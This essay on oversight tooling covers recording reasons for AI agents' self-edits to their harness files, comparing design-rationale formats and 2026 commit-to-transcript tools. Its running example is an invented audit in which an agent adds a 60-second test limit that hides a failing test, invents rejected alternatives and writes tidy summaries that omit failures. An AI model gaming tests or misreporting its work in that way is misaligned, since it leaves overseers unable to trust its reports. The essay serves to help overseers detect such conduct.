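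An overseer can test whether a current model could stand in for a human labeller. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of at least three human labels on each item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the panel gets worse. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. Of 201 model-dataset pairings, 35.3% passed with a standard prompt and 47.3% with the best prompt for each model. About 100 items are often enough if agreement among the human labellers is at least 0.2. The invented audit, with two investigators and 60 commits, is too small for this test. Its investigators could still use a model to find candidate passages, then read and label those passages themselves.

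## Why earlier schemes for recording design reasons fell out of use

In the invented audit, 27 of 60 harness edits had no recorded need. An obvious remedy is to make the agent give its reasons in a set format every time it edits the harness. Engineers tried this with human authors for decades, under the name design rationale, but most of the formats have fallen out of use. The most common complaint was that nobody had time to fill them in. An agent can do so in seconds, so the old formats may deserve another trial, but text written with so little effort is also weaker evidence.

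### Three formats for one decision

The design theorist Horst Rittel was the first to argue for recording design reasons systematically, according to Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991), in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*. Rittel held that no objective test can settle what a design problem is or who is right about it. Designers settle such things by judgement, so a useful record has to include the debate. Rittel's format, IBIS (Issue-Based Information System), has three kinds of entry. An issue is a question, a position is a possible answer, and an argument supports or opposes a position. For the 60-second rule, the record might look like this:

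```
Issue: What should the agent do about test runs that hang?
  Position: Stop every test run after 60 seconds.  [chosen]
    + It leaves time to finish the task.
    - A sound test that takes longer never finishes.
  Position: Repair the test that hangs.
    + It removes the cause.
    - It could take the rest of the session.
```

*Representing Hard-to-Formalise, Contextualised, Multidisciplinary, Organisational Knowledge* (Buckingham Shum, 1997) gives a scenario of how recording design reasons should help. A team debates several issues in June and rejects some ideas. In September the same issues become urgent, the team reopens the record, and some of the rejected ideas now make sense. An overseer who has time to repair a test could likewise find that option already recorded.

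QOC (questions, options, criteria), which Allan MacLean and colleagues published in 1991, judges every option by the same criteria. For the question "How should the agent deal with tests that hang?", a QOC record could be a small grid, where a plus means that the option meets the criterion:

| Option | Saves session time | Lets slow tests finish | Needs no code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every run after 60 seconds | + | − | + |
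| Repair the test that hangs | − | + | − |
| Run slow tests separately at night | + | + | − |

Both formats record the alternatives considered, which commit messages almost never mention, but neither has a place for the event that started the discussion, such as a test run that hung.

An architecture decision record does have one. It is a short text file about a single decision, usually stored in the project's repository. *Motivation and Definitions*, a guide to the practice, credits a 2011 blog post by Michael Nygard with making it popular. Nygard's format has a title and four parts:

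```
12. Stop test runs after 60 seconds
Status: Accepted
Context: A run of tests/test_retry.py hung for 28 minutes.
Decision: The agent stops any test run after 60 seconds.
Consequences: Sessions no longer stall. Slow tests never finish.
```

In Nygard's format for architecture decision records, the context section describes the need behind a decision, and the consequences section includes its side effects. The format has no section for rejected alternatives, though some later templates add one.

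### How the formats did in use

Janet Burge's *Design rationale* (2008) reviews more than 30 years of research and finds that many projects, perhaps most, had little or no empirical evaluation.

In 1996, Laurent Karsenty ran one of the few direct tests of whether such records help a later reader. Designers who had to reuse a mechanical engineering design received documents describing the solution and the reasons for its design decisions. Sutcliffe and Ryan's *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* reports that the documents answered 41% of the designers' questions. The unanswered ones included questions about how the device carried out its function, which a record of reasons isn't meant to cover. Burge instead takes the 41% as a share of only the questions about reasons, which would mean the documents failed to answer most of the questions they were meant for. On either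 account, designers who had the reasons in writing still needed other sources.

Sutcliffe and Ryan tested QOC in 1997. They taught it to about a dozen software designers for 20 minutes, then gave the group 15 minutes to plan a safety device for a gas jet. The designers compared options such as software control and hardware interlocks by criteria such as low cost and robustness. But 31% of what they said was about the notation, more than any other topic. For example, they argued over whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion.

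Eight months later, none of the seven designers who gave further feedback had used QOC again. Five said they had no opportunity, and two found it inappropriate. The designers had practised for only about half an hour, and Sutcliffe and Ryan attribute much of the talk about notation to its novelty. They also note that no manager had encouraged the designers to use QOC. The designers explained that they mostly added features to existing software and reused existing designs, so they seldom had a fresh set of options to compare. This is a more serious problem for harness edits, because an agent that adds a line to an instruction file is in much the same position. Buckingham Shum (1995) similarly found QOC unsuitable when a designer is developing one complex option in depth.

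IBIS has the longest record of field use. Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005) recount its history in *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*. Their co-author Jeff Conklin helped build gIBIS, the first graphical version, in the late 1980s. After what they call limited success in an industrial case study, Conklin and others launched a commercial version, QuestMap. One organisation used it for about a decade, but such cases were rare and the product eventually left the market. Its successor, Compendium, had been used on more than 100 projects by 2005.

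The team argues that early researchers treated IBIS as a software problem when it was really a skill. In its approach, a trained person maps the debate on a shared screen during the meeting. Participants benefit at once because they can see that the group has heard their view, and after a while they complain if the map leaves it out. This is a fair reply to the charge that nobody can use IBIS. However, the team built the tools, and much of its evidence is anecdotal by its own account. A map that helps the people in a meeting also might not help a stranger a year later.

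In *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale*, Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues (2008) asked 81 software architects and designers how often they used each of nine kinds of reason and how often they wrote them down. For six of these kinds, the table shows the percentage of respondents who chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale.

| Kind of reason | Use it often | Document it often |
|---|---|---|
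| Constraints | 87.6% | 82.7% |
| Assumptions | 64.1% | 79.0% |
| Benefits | 85.3% | 69.1% |
| Trade-offs between alternatives | 64.2% | 49.4% |
| Certainty that the design would work | 85.2% | 46.9% |
| Weaknesses | 55.6% | 35.8% |

The architects wrote down weaknesses least often, and Tang and colleagues suspect this is because architects tend to present good news. Agents' reports also favor good news. The figure for constraints is surprising, because Sun and colleagues found no constraints in the records of 63 commits. Architects may state constraints in design documents that nobody links to a commit, or they may overestimate how much they write. The percentages are rough, because the survey relied on the architects' own answers and the researchers recruited them through their own contacts and former students.

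Decision records are doing better than IBIS or QOC did, but few projects use them. Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023), in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, found that adoption on GitHub was low, though rising every year. About half of the repositories with any records had only one to five, so many teams probably tried the format and stopped. *Architecture Decision Records Adoption Impact and Developer Engagement* (2026) still describes adoption as inconsistent. A count of records also can't show whether a team keeps them up to date.

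### The writer does the work and someone else benefits

The best-supported explanation comes from research on software for groups. In *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (1988), Grudin argued that such software tends to fail when the people who have to do extra work are not the ones who benefit. Recording design reasons closely fits this pattern. As Buckingham Shum and colleagues put it, no designer will enter good reasons purely for an unknown person with an unknown task at some unknown time.

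The survey supports this. Only 9.9% of the architects gave "not useful" as a reason for not documenting, while 60.5% cited a lack of time or budget. In a thesis on architectural decisions, Tofan adds that architects put off documenting indefinitely to avoid interrupting their design work, then forget the reasons or change jobs. Anton Jansen and Jan Bosch called this loss "knowledge vaporization". Decision records narrow the gap between writer and reader because they are short and serve the team that writes them. GitHub's *Why Write ADRs* tells developers that the records are "for future you".

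An agent has no competing deadline and will fill in a decision record whenever its instructions require one. The burden then falls on the reader. If each of the 200 harness commits in the invented audit came with a 300-word record, the overseer would have to read 60,000 words, which would take about four hours at 250 words a minute, before checking any claims. Some of the architects thought that low-impact decisions needed no record. A similar rule would suit an agent, which could write a sentence or two for most edits and a full record for any that affect permissions, logging or tests.

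Another option is to keep a full record instead of writing down reasons. Buckingham Shum and colleagues considered this for human teams and concluded that a video of every design meeting would not make a useful archive, because nobody could find anything in it. A session trace is easier to use because it is searchable text. The overseer in the example found both the hang and the failing test with one search, but only after working out which words to search for.

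The same team also worked on a NASA project in which scientists on Earth had to follow decisions by a simulated Mars crew. They linked each entry in the crew's IBIS map to the video of the meeting, so someone who clicked on an argument saw the discussion from just before the crew recorded it. A short reason linked to a line in the agent's session trace would work the same way and take far less effort to produce.

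### Structure before the author is ready

IBIS and QOC also require designers to organize what they write. Buckingham Shum and colleagues studied video of designers learning QOC and identified four tasks that the notation adds to the design work: separating ideas that someone expressed together, deciding whether each is a question, an option or a criterion, giving it a short name, and linking it to the rest. Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall saw the same problem in many kinds of software that require users to sort their ideas into categories. People often don't know which category an idea belongs in until they have finished thinking, so when a form requires them to choose earlier, they choose badly or leave the category blank.

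An agent can do this sorting from the log after the session, so the notation no longer has to interrupt the design work. The typical failure with human authors was an empty field, but an agent with nothing to report is likely to fill the field with a plausible entry that corresponds to nothing in the session, like the alternatives that Argus invented for some commits.

A simple calculation shows how much this weakens the record. Let $a$ mean that the author really considered an alternative before the edit, and $w$ that the record lists it. Then

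$$P(a \mid w) = \frac{P(w \mid a)\,P(a)}{P(w \mid a)\,P(a) + P(w \mid \neg a)\,P(\neg a)}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers and agents both consider a particular alternative in half of their design decisions. A busy engineer lists it in 20% of the cases where they considered it and 2% of the cases where they didn't. An agent that must fill in a field for alternatives lists it in 95% and 60% of those cases, respectively. If the engineer's record lists the alternative, there is a 91% chance that they considered it. For the agent, the chance is only 61%, even though its records look far more complete.

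A blank field is more informative from the agent than from the engineer. With the same figures, an engineer who leaves out an alternative has a 45% chance of having considered it, compared with 11% for the agent. The format should therefore let the agent write "none considered" without penalty. It could also require a trace line for each alternative the agent says it tried. An overseer could rarely confirm alternatives the agent only thought about, because they would leave no tool call.

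### Records that go out of date

Some of the architects saw no point in recording reasons because technology and designs change too quickly. Suppose someone repairs the database behind the hanging test in August. The decision record still gives the hang as its context, which was accurate in June but is now misleading.

How much a record's age matters depends on the reader. Someone deciding whether to keep the rule needs to know whether tests still hang. An overseer asking why the agent added the rule needs the statement from June, which is as useful for that purpose now as when it was written.

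Human teams seldom revise old records. An agent could check the relevant record every time it edits the file, which would remove most of the problem of outdated records for someone deciding whether to keep a rule. But revising the record could also destroy the evidence of why the rule was first adopted. If the agent decided in September that the rule's main benefit was now lower cost, and rewrote the context to match, the record would give a reason that played no part in the June decision. Nygard's convention avoids this because a team that changes its mind writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded without changing its text.

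### Knowledge that stays with the makers

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur had a more basic objection, which would apply even to complete and current records. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds of how the program solves the problem, rather than the program itself. With that theory, they can judge how to handle a new demand or an unexpected result.

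Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. The death becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team can revive the program only by rebuilding the theory, which Naur considered "strictly impossible" from documentation alone. He thought newcomers had to work closely with people who already had the theory.

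Each new agent session starts from files, so by Naur's standard a harness that only agents maintain is dead between sessions, and a newcomer has no one to work with. But coding agents regularly repair programs whose authors they can't consult, so Naur's "strictly impossible" looks too strong if applied to whether a newcomer can make a sound change.

The claim is more convincing when applied to recovering the original reasons. An agent that reads an unfamiliar harness builds a new theory that fits the files, and at least three theories fit the 60-second rule. With a good theory, the agent could change the rule safely, but the overseer still wouldn't know which of the three led to the rule.

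The overseer's question is also narrower than Naur's. An overseer can learn that one test run hung and another failed without reconstructing a whole theory of the harness. Two sentences can record both events, but not the judgement that connected them to the edit, such as why a time limit seemed better than a repair.

### Tidy accounts written afterwards

In *A rational design process*, Parnas and Clements (1986) argue that nobody can derive a real product step by step from precise requirements, but that designers should hide the messiness of the real design by writing the documents such a process would have produced. They call this faking it in the paper's subtitle. The documents support design reviews, serve as a reference during coding and guide later maintainers. Parnas and Clements consider them worth much more than the usual documentation, which people write as an afterthought.

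That is good advice for helping a maintainer, who wants to understand the design, not relive its discovery. It helps much less with investigating a motive. A tidy rationale justifies the decision without showing that the author had that justification in mind at the time, and it can leave out the event that prompted the decision. For example, "Long test runs use up session time, so the agent limits them" is a sound justification for the 60-second rule, but it would be equally sound under any of the three rival explanations.

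An agent's closing summary is usually this kind of account, because the agent writes it after finishing the work. The summary may also make the work look tidier than it was, as did the reports in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study that resembled an abandoned plan.

Both kinds of text are cheap for an agent to write, so a project can ask for both, provided that each has a time and a label:

```
Noted at 14:52, before the edit:
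  test_retry.py hung from 14:02 (trace line 212).
  test_backoff_limit failed at 14:44 (trace line 232).
Written at 15:15, for the commit:
  Long test runs use up session time, so the agent limits them.
```

The later text can change when the justification does, but the earlier note should not. The agent chooses what to put in the earlier note, so it is a self-report and could leave out the failing test. But it gives the overseer two lines of the trace to read first, and if the harness supplies the timestamp, the overseer can tell that the agent wrote the note before there was any result to explain.

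## Formats that attach reasons and transcripts to commits

A note that cites two lines of a session trace is useful only if the overseer can find the trace from the commit. Git doesn't link the two, but several tools and proposals from 2026 do. In some, the agent writes its reasons into the commit message. Others link each committed line to the conversation that produced it, or copy the whole session into the repository.

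An overseer can quickly check whether a project uses one of them:

```
$ git log -1 --format='%(trailers)' 9b7e3f1
$ git ls-remote origin 'refs/notes/*' 'refs/tracy*' 'refs/heads/entire/*'
```

The first command prints the commit's trailers, which are labelled, machine-readable lines at the end of the commit message. The second lists any notes, hidden references and session branches on the server. A normal clone doesn't download notes or hidden references, so an overseer who looks only at a local copy could miss them.

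### Reasons in the commit message

*Lore* proposes that agents write their reasons as trailers. Its nine trailers cover constraints, rejected alternatives, the author's confidence, how far any damage could spread, how easily someone could reverse the change, instructions for later authors, what the author tested, what they didn't test, and related commits. All are optional. For the 60-second rule, the message might look like this:

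```
Keep hung test runs from using up the session

tests/test_retry.py started at 14:02 and had printed nothing by 14:30.

Constraint: The agent cannot edit the enforced time limit
Rejected: Repair the hanging test | could take the rest of the session
Confidence: medium
Scope-risk: wide
Reversibility: clean
Directive: Remove this rule once the test no longer hangs
Not-tested: Tests that need more than 60 seconds
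```

Lore has trailers for constraints and alternatives, which commit messages usually omit, but none for the need behind a change. That need belongs in the first line or the paragraph below it, so an agent could fill in every trailer without naming the event that prompted the edit. Projects can add their own trailers, and one that cites evidence, such as `Evidence: session.log lines 212, 232`, would point to that event.

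Git can already search these records. This command lists what the agent admitted it had not tested each time it edited its instructions:

```
$ git log --format='%h %(trailers:key=Not-tested,valueonly)' -- CLAUDE.md AGENTS.md
```

With that answer, the overseer would go straight to the slow tests. Such an admission is also more credible than a claim of success, judging by the final reports in *AgentSWE*.

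Lore's main purpose is to inform later agents. Before changing a file, an agent would load the file's past constraints and rejected ideas so that it doesn't try the rejected ideas again. A `Directive` trailer therefore works as a standing instruction, but an overseer who reads only the instruction file, AGENTS.md, would not see it.

The paper acknowledges that Lore doesn't solve the problem of trust but argues that a fixed structure at least makes the records easier to audit. This structure helps with a claim such as "started at 14:02", which the overseer can look up, but much less with a rejected alternative that the agent only says it considered.

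Lore is still a proposal. An independent researcher published it in March 2026 with a plan for a test but no results. In the plan, two teams would work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with conventional messages. The measures would include how often agents succeed and how often they suggest an idea that someone has already rejected. With only one team on each side, a difference could easily come from the teams rather than from Lore. The plan also has no check on whether the trailers are true.

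### Links from lines to conversations

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for recording which lines an AI wrote and in which conversation. A record for the 60-second rule could look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "7c1f0a52-...",
  "timestamp": "2026-06-11T15:15:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "e83b0d7..." },
  "files": [{
    "path": "CLAUDE.md",
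    "conversations": [{
      "url": "(address of the conversation)",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "..." },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 41, "end_line": 41,
                   "content_hash": "murmur3:..." }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The overseer learns from the record that a model wrote line 41, which model it was, and where to find the conversation. The record has no field for why the model wrote the line. The conversation's address is optional, so a valid record may omit it. The standard also lets each tool decide where to keep the records.

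To look up a line, the overseer runs `git blame` and then finds the record for the commit it reports. For this rule, `git blame` reports the September commit that moved the text to AGENTS.md, so the record would lead to a conversation about moving files. The content hash is meant to track text that moves, but the July formatting commit changed the bullet mark and therefore the hash. The overseer would still have to trace the line back to June before looking for a record.

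Agent Trace is at an early stage. In April 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) advised teams to assess it and named three tools with early support (Cline, OpenCode and Git AI), but gave no usage figures. In late November it was still version 0.1.0 and open for comments. Its sample records give the version as "0.1.0", but its schema rejects this because a version can have only two numbers. Cursor supplies example code that records a trace whenever a file changes, but does not specify how tools should handle rebases, merges and text that an agent writes with a script. Scripted text matters for self-modifications because an agent can add a rule to CLAUDE.md with one shell command instead of its editing tool.

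Git AI and Cursor Blame show this kind of link in the editor. *Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026) reports in an October 2026 comparison that both tools link each line to the session that produced it and show a short summary. *Lore* describes a Git AI command that lets an agent ask about the original intent behind the code it is editing. But the session behind the 60-second rule was mostly about a payment bug, so an accurate summary of it could omit the time limit.

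Albu and colleagues built their own tool, Tracybot, partly to avoid this problem. It links a line to a smaller unit: the prompt that led the agent to change the files, the planning prompts before it, the agent's replies and the resulting changes. For Claude Code, it treats up to five earlier prompts that changed no files as planning prompts. This is better than linking to a single prompt, which may just be "go ahead".

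Tracybot saves a snapshot of the files after each edit the agent makes. It links the snapshots to the commit with a Git note, a short text that Git stores separately so that the commit itself doesn't change. If the agent first wrote a limit of 300 seconds and then replaced it with 60, the snapshots would show both values, even if the commit contained only the second.

All these tools work best when a developer's prompt explains the change. But nobody asked for the 60-second rule, so the linked prompt would be a request to fix the payment client, and the reason for the rule would appear only if the agent mentioned it in a reply. Tracybot doesn't group the outputs of the agent's commands with a change, so the hang and the failing test would also be missing unless the agent mentioned them.

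A tool that attributes lines must also decide when an edited line stops being the agent's work. Tracybot compares the old and new versions of each changed block using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, and by default keeps the attribution if the score is above 0.75. If the July formatting commit had changed only the 60-second rule, the score would have been about 0.84, counting the bullet mark as one of eight words. But the commit changed a whole list at once. In a long list of rules of this length, the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four words are about 7/8, 6/8, 5/8 and 4/8, and the score is

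$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{6}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{8}\cdot\tfrac{4}{8}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.67$$

Tracybot would then attribute the rules to a person, although its full list would still include the original conversation. Longer rules would score higher.

The evidence for Tracybot is mostly about whether people like it. Of 24 survey participants, 21 rated its representation of a developer's intent at least four out of six for clarity. They judged screenshots and didn't use the tool, and 19 of them had at most two years of professional experience. Tracybot can export a conversation as a decision record, but the developer has to write the reasons for the decision and its consequences.

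### A link to a hosted log

GitHub's cloud-based coding agent takes a simpler approach. As GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* explains, each commit names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and has a trailer with the address of the session log:

```
Limit test runs to 60 seconds

Agent-Logs-Url: (address of the session log)
Co-authored-by: (the person who assigned the task)
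```

The overseer no longer has to work out which session produced the commit, although the message itself is no more informative than before. If Copilot had written the 60-second rule, the log should show the hang and the failing test. The repository would hold only the log's address, so the overseer would depend on GitHub to keep the log.

GitHub already ships this feature in a commercial product but gives no figures on how often people follow the links. The feature covers only the cloud agent. Agents that run on a developer's own machine often commit under the developer's name, and whether they leave any label can depend on personal settings. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company project in which 293 of 1,019 commits had a trailer naming an AI co-author. Only two of the five developers used the trailer, so the true number of commits containing an agent's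 work was higher. A missing trailer is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the commit.

### The whole session in the repository

Entire, an open-source tool that launched in February 2026, saves the transcript itself. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, built their collection of coding sessions from its public logs. Once a developer turns it on, Entire records the prompts, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results, and the transcripts of any subagents it starts. It puts them on a separate branch in checkpoints, each linked to a commit. The overseer can search the branch without leaving the current one (the file name and log lines are simplified):

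```
$ git fetch origin entire/checkpoints/v1
$ git grep -nE "no output|FAILED" FETCH_HEAD
FETCH_HEAD:218/session.log:214: 14:30:02 stopped pytest tests/test_retry.py (no output)
FETCH_HEAD:218/session.log:232: 14:44:50 result FAILED test_backoff_limit (190 s)
```

Of the formats in use, this one would preserve the most about the 60-second rule, because it keeps events that the agent never mentioned. But if a developer abandons everything the agent produced in a session, the log of that session never reaches the repository. Suppose the agent added the rule because test runs had hung in three sessions that week. The logs of those sessions would show why the rule was needed, but any from sessions that ended with nothing to commit could be missing.

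A session can lead to several commits, and several sessions can contribute to one commit. Baumann and colleagues could match lines to sessions unambiguously for only 47.7% of sessions.

Entire has the best adoption figures of these tools, though they come from a small base. SWE-chat grew from 205 public repositories in April 2026 to 707 in September, with almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. SWE-chat leaves out private projects and anyone who hasn't chosen to publish their logs.

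*Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (Guo, 2026) presents Rekal, a tool that also keeps sessions on separate branches, one for each author. Rekal removes secrets and anonymises file paths before saving anything, and shares only sessions whose commits reached the main branch. It doesn't store diffs, since Git can supply those from the commit.

Guo is one of the few to test whether such records answer questions about reasons. For a "why" question, Rekal searches many sessions for turns that contain words like "because", "instead of" and "rejected". A model then writes an account in which each claim cites a turn and a commit. When the question was why a team had chosen a particular batch-job system, the single-session search failed, as did gathering turns with only four search terms. A model acting as judge rated an account based on 30 relevant turns satisfactory.

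The wider results are inconclusive. Guo asked 15 questions about each of two projects, and the reported averages imply that only three in each set were "why" questions. On those questions, the gathered accounts scored 0.33 out of 1 for one project and 0.50 for the other, while a plain description of the second project's structure scored 1.00. The judge rated whether the material was enough to answer the question, not whether the reason was true. Guo concludes that the main limit is reasoning that agents never put into words, which no search can find.

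### Every step as a commit

A more thorough option is to commit each step of the agent's work as it happens. *GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, H S and Krishnan, 2026) does this for a model that solves science and mathematics questions. Each approach the model tries becomes a commit, with its score in a Git note and its outcome in a tag. Abandoned attempts remain in the history, and Git can compare the text of a successful attempt with that of a failed one.

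An agent that worked this way would leave a commit for the test run that hung, one for the test that failed and one for the new rule, in that order. If it had tried to repair the hanging test first, the history would include that attempt too. The attempt would be better evidence that the agent considered an alternative than a `Rejected` trailer, because the agent would have had to start the repair to record it.

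Commits add little time. Shekar and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds for each write, compared with half a millisecond for a plain text file. Sessions in SWE-chat average roughly 110 tool calls, so committing after each call would add less than two seconds per session. But the measurement used 40 short notes, and commits in a large repository can take longer.

They also tested whether past records made the model more accurate. On new problems, none of the four kinds of memory they tried, including Git, did so reliably. Their case for Git is therefore about auditing. They concede that a plain log with a search tool and a hash for each entry would provide much of the same benefit. Git adds merging, signed authorship and familiar tools such as blame and bisect.

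Systems that improve their own harness often keep its versions in Git and the records about them in a separate store. *VISTA* (2026), which evolves harnesses for robot agents, makes each version a commit and links it to test results and selection decisions stored outside Git. Rejected versions stay available, but if the system copies an idea from an older version without merging it, Git doesn't record the connection. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for scientific research, saves the agents' conversations and intermediate results after every query and labels its commits with the same round and query, so a reader can see what the agents were working from and what was on disk at each step.

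### Short reasons or full transcripts

The people who build these formats disagree about what to keep. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a project should keep its decisions, reasons and verified behaviour but discard the transcript, because much of a long session is dead ends. The argument for Lore is similar, since a conversation about one feature can run to thousands of tokens, while a dozen trailers fit easily in a later agent's context window.

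Albu and colleagues reply that a summary leaves out the options and the reasons for choosing between them. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends publishing transcripts and argues that reading a dated history of prompts alongside the Git history can help show why agents made their decisions.

Sessions in SWE-chat average about 650 logged events, and nobody will read that many to understand a one-line edit. Searching them is also difficult. In Guo's tests, a simple word search of raw transcripts almost never ranked the right session near the top, because command output and duplicated text interfered with the ranking. Transcripts can also expose secrets. Although developers had already published the logs in SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues removed passwords, access keys and personal details before releasing the collection.

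Another objection is that transcripts contain little reasoning. In the September release of SWE-chat, more than 6,600 of almost 18,000 sessions (about 37%) include reasoning text. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found it in 11.5% of a smaller set. The two counts may use different definitions, but most sessions still have none.

This objection is weaker than it looks for an overseer. The hang and the failing test, which are the useful evidence about the 60-second rule, appear in the results of the agent's commands, so a transcript without any reasoning would still contain them. Dead ends are also useful, because an abandoned repair records an alternative the agent tried.

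A distilled record is a self-report, which is a more basic weakness when the agent's conduct is in question. An agent that added the rule to avoid a failing test could write the sample Lore message above, leaving out the failure, without stating anything false.

A project that can keep only one kind of record should keep the transcript, because someone can write a summary from it years later but can't reconstruct it from a summary. Keeping both is better and adds only a few lines to each commit. The trailers then index the transcript, giving a line number for each event, and the transcript shows whether those events happened and what else happened.

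No study of these formats has measured whether they help people find the right reason for a change. Albu and colleagues suggest comparing reviewers with and without Tracybot, and comparing full conversations with summaries. An audit with planted changes would be a stricter test.

The table shows where an overseer would find each part of the rationale for a self-modification. "If stated" means the part is recorded only if the agent or a person mentioned it. "Via link" means the record contains only its address. Unlike a change manifest, none of these formats calls for the agent to predict results, so the last column covers only checks made before the commit.

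| Format | Goal | Need | Constraints | Alternatives | Side effects | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lore | First line | Message text, if stated | Own trailer | Own trailer | Partly, in two trailers | Own trailers |
| Agent Trace | Via link, if any | Via link, if any | Via link, if any | Via link, if any | Via link, if any | Via link, if any |
| Git AI | Session summary, which may omit the edit | Via link | Via link | Via link | Via link | Via link |
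| Tracybot | If stated | If stated | If stated | If stated; earlier edits in snapshots | If stated | If stated |
| Copilot log link | Commit title; more via link | Via link | Via link | Via link | Via link | Via link |
| Entire | If stated | Events in the session | If stated | Attempts in the session | If they appeared in the session | Tests run in the session |
| A commit for each step | If stated | Steps before the edit | If stated | Abandoned attempts | If they appeared in a step | Scores or test results |

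## Keeping the records complete and unaltered

None of these formats helps if the record has disappeared or changed by the time an overseer needs it. A log can expire, a team can delete text to protect someone's privacy, and an agent can delete a note while tidying the file that contains it. Someone can also alter a record to hide what happened, which requires different protection.

### Notes inside the harness files

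The simplest place for a reason is beside the rule it explains:

```
- Stop any test run after 60 seconds. (Added 11 June 2026:
  tests/test_retry.py hung for 28 minutes. See pull request 218.)
```

The note goes wherever the file goes, but the next agent to rewrite the file can drop it, with or without the rule.

The best evidence on what survives rewriting comes from research on plagiarism. In *What Survives Self-Evolution*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the owner of a leaked harness could still recognise it after a plagiarist ran it through an automatic rewriting system. They hid the owner's mark in a table that an agent used to find objects in a text-based household game. The table listed the most likely places for each of 61 kinds of object, and the mark was the order in which it listed places that were about equally likely. The models that rewrote the harness were not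 told about the mark.

In one experiment, the team placed different comments of the same length above the table. One accurately described the entries as estimates from 3,493 training games. Models then rewrote the file in response to stored feedback, with no scoring step to reject bad versions. The team tested a readable table that named the places and a coded one that used numbers referring to a separate list. They counted a table as lost if the rewrite changed it or the code no longer used it.

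| Comment above the table | Qwen3.6, coded table lost | Qwen3.6, readable table lost | gpt-6-luna, coded table lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 16.1% | 62.7% |
| Unrelated description | 54.8% | 20.3% | 64.5% |
| True account of its origin | 23.3% | 18.9% | 61.8% |
| Instruction to keep it | 11.4% | 9.4% | 38.2% |

With the account, Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, lost the coded table less than half as often, while the unrelated comment had no detectable effect. When Qwen3.6 deleted a table, it usually described the table as hard-coded or static, so the account may have made the numbers look less arbitrary. The account made no difference to the readable table, which Qwen3.6 seldom lost, and had no detectable effect on gpt-6-luna, a model from OpenAI. The instruction's lead over the account may be smaller than it looks, because the team left out the many Qwen3.6 replies that hit the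 length limit. With twice the limit, the loss rate was about 20% with the account and 16% with the instruction.

A scoring step does little to protect a note. Li and colleagues write the chance that one proposed rewrite costs the harness its mark as

$$h = r \cdot d \cdot A$$

where $r$ is the chance that the rewrite touches the right part of the harness, $d$ the chance that it drops the mark, and $A$ the chance that the system accepts the result. A note that has no effect on the score gives the system no reason to reject a version without it. Even the table, which helped the agent, got no measurable protection when each decision rested on only three games.

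Losses also accumulate over successive edits. In full runs with scoring, the account reduced the share of accepted edits that lost the coded table from 20 of 68 to 6 of 50. If each accepted edit had the same 12% chance of losing a note, the note would have a 28% chance of surviving ten of them. Lost material is unlikely to be restored, because the rewriting model is given only the current version. Of 358 proposals that started from a harness with a missing table, one restored it.

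The most complete losses came from gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. In 153 of 157 new files, it copied a few rows and wrote a comment like "same as original" in place of the rest. GEPA, the system running the rewrites, replaces the whole file with the model's reply, so it saved the placeholder as the new version. The file still loaded, but with an empty or unusable table. A reminder to write out the complete file barely helped. When the same model ran in a different system and submitted only the lines to change, it lost the table in about 4% of rewrites.

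These experiments used copied harnesses and one game, and the figures count only tables, not the comments above them. The closest evidence on explanatory text comes from a test that put a licence notice at the top of the file. Qwen3.6 kept the notice word for word in 98% of rewrites and gpt-oss-120b in 89%, while gpt-6-luna always reworded it but nearly always kept the copyright and attribution lines. A note about a rule's origin might also survive if it looked equally formal, but nobody has tested that.

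The effect of the editing format is the finding most likely to apply to an agent's own harness. A team can have its agent edit instruction files line by line and can reject any edit that replaces text with a placeholder. An instruction never to delete a rule is riskier because it also preserves bad rules. For example, it would have preserved the 60-second rule, which kept the failing test hidden.

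Agents lose similar details when they condense their notes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, warns that a summary can drop the exact identifier or date that a later action needs. A note shortened to "Tests hung in June" is still true, but an overseer can no longer use it to find the event in the trace.

### Losses around the repository

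If the team commits every version of the file, Git still has a note that an agent dropped. Other records are easier to lose.

| Record | How it disappears | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Git's local log of replaced commits | Entries expire, by default after 30 days if the branch no longer includes the commit | Put a tag on the commit |
| Session files on a developer's machine | Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default | Copy them elsewhere when the session ends |
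| Hosted logs and conversations | The host deletes them, or the team changes host, and the link goes dead | Save a copy, and quote the key lines in the commit |
| Git notes | An ordinary clone leaves them behind, and a rebased commit can lose its note | Push and fetch notes explicitly |
| A branch of session records | Someone deletes it while clearing out old branches | Block its deletion in the host's settings |

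These commands save most of what the server still has:

```
$ git fetch origin 'refs/notes/*:refs/notes/*'
$ git clone --mirror (address of the repository) archive.git
$ git -C archive.git bundle create ../2026-06-30.bundle --all
```

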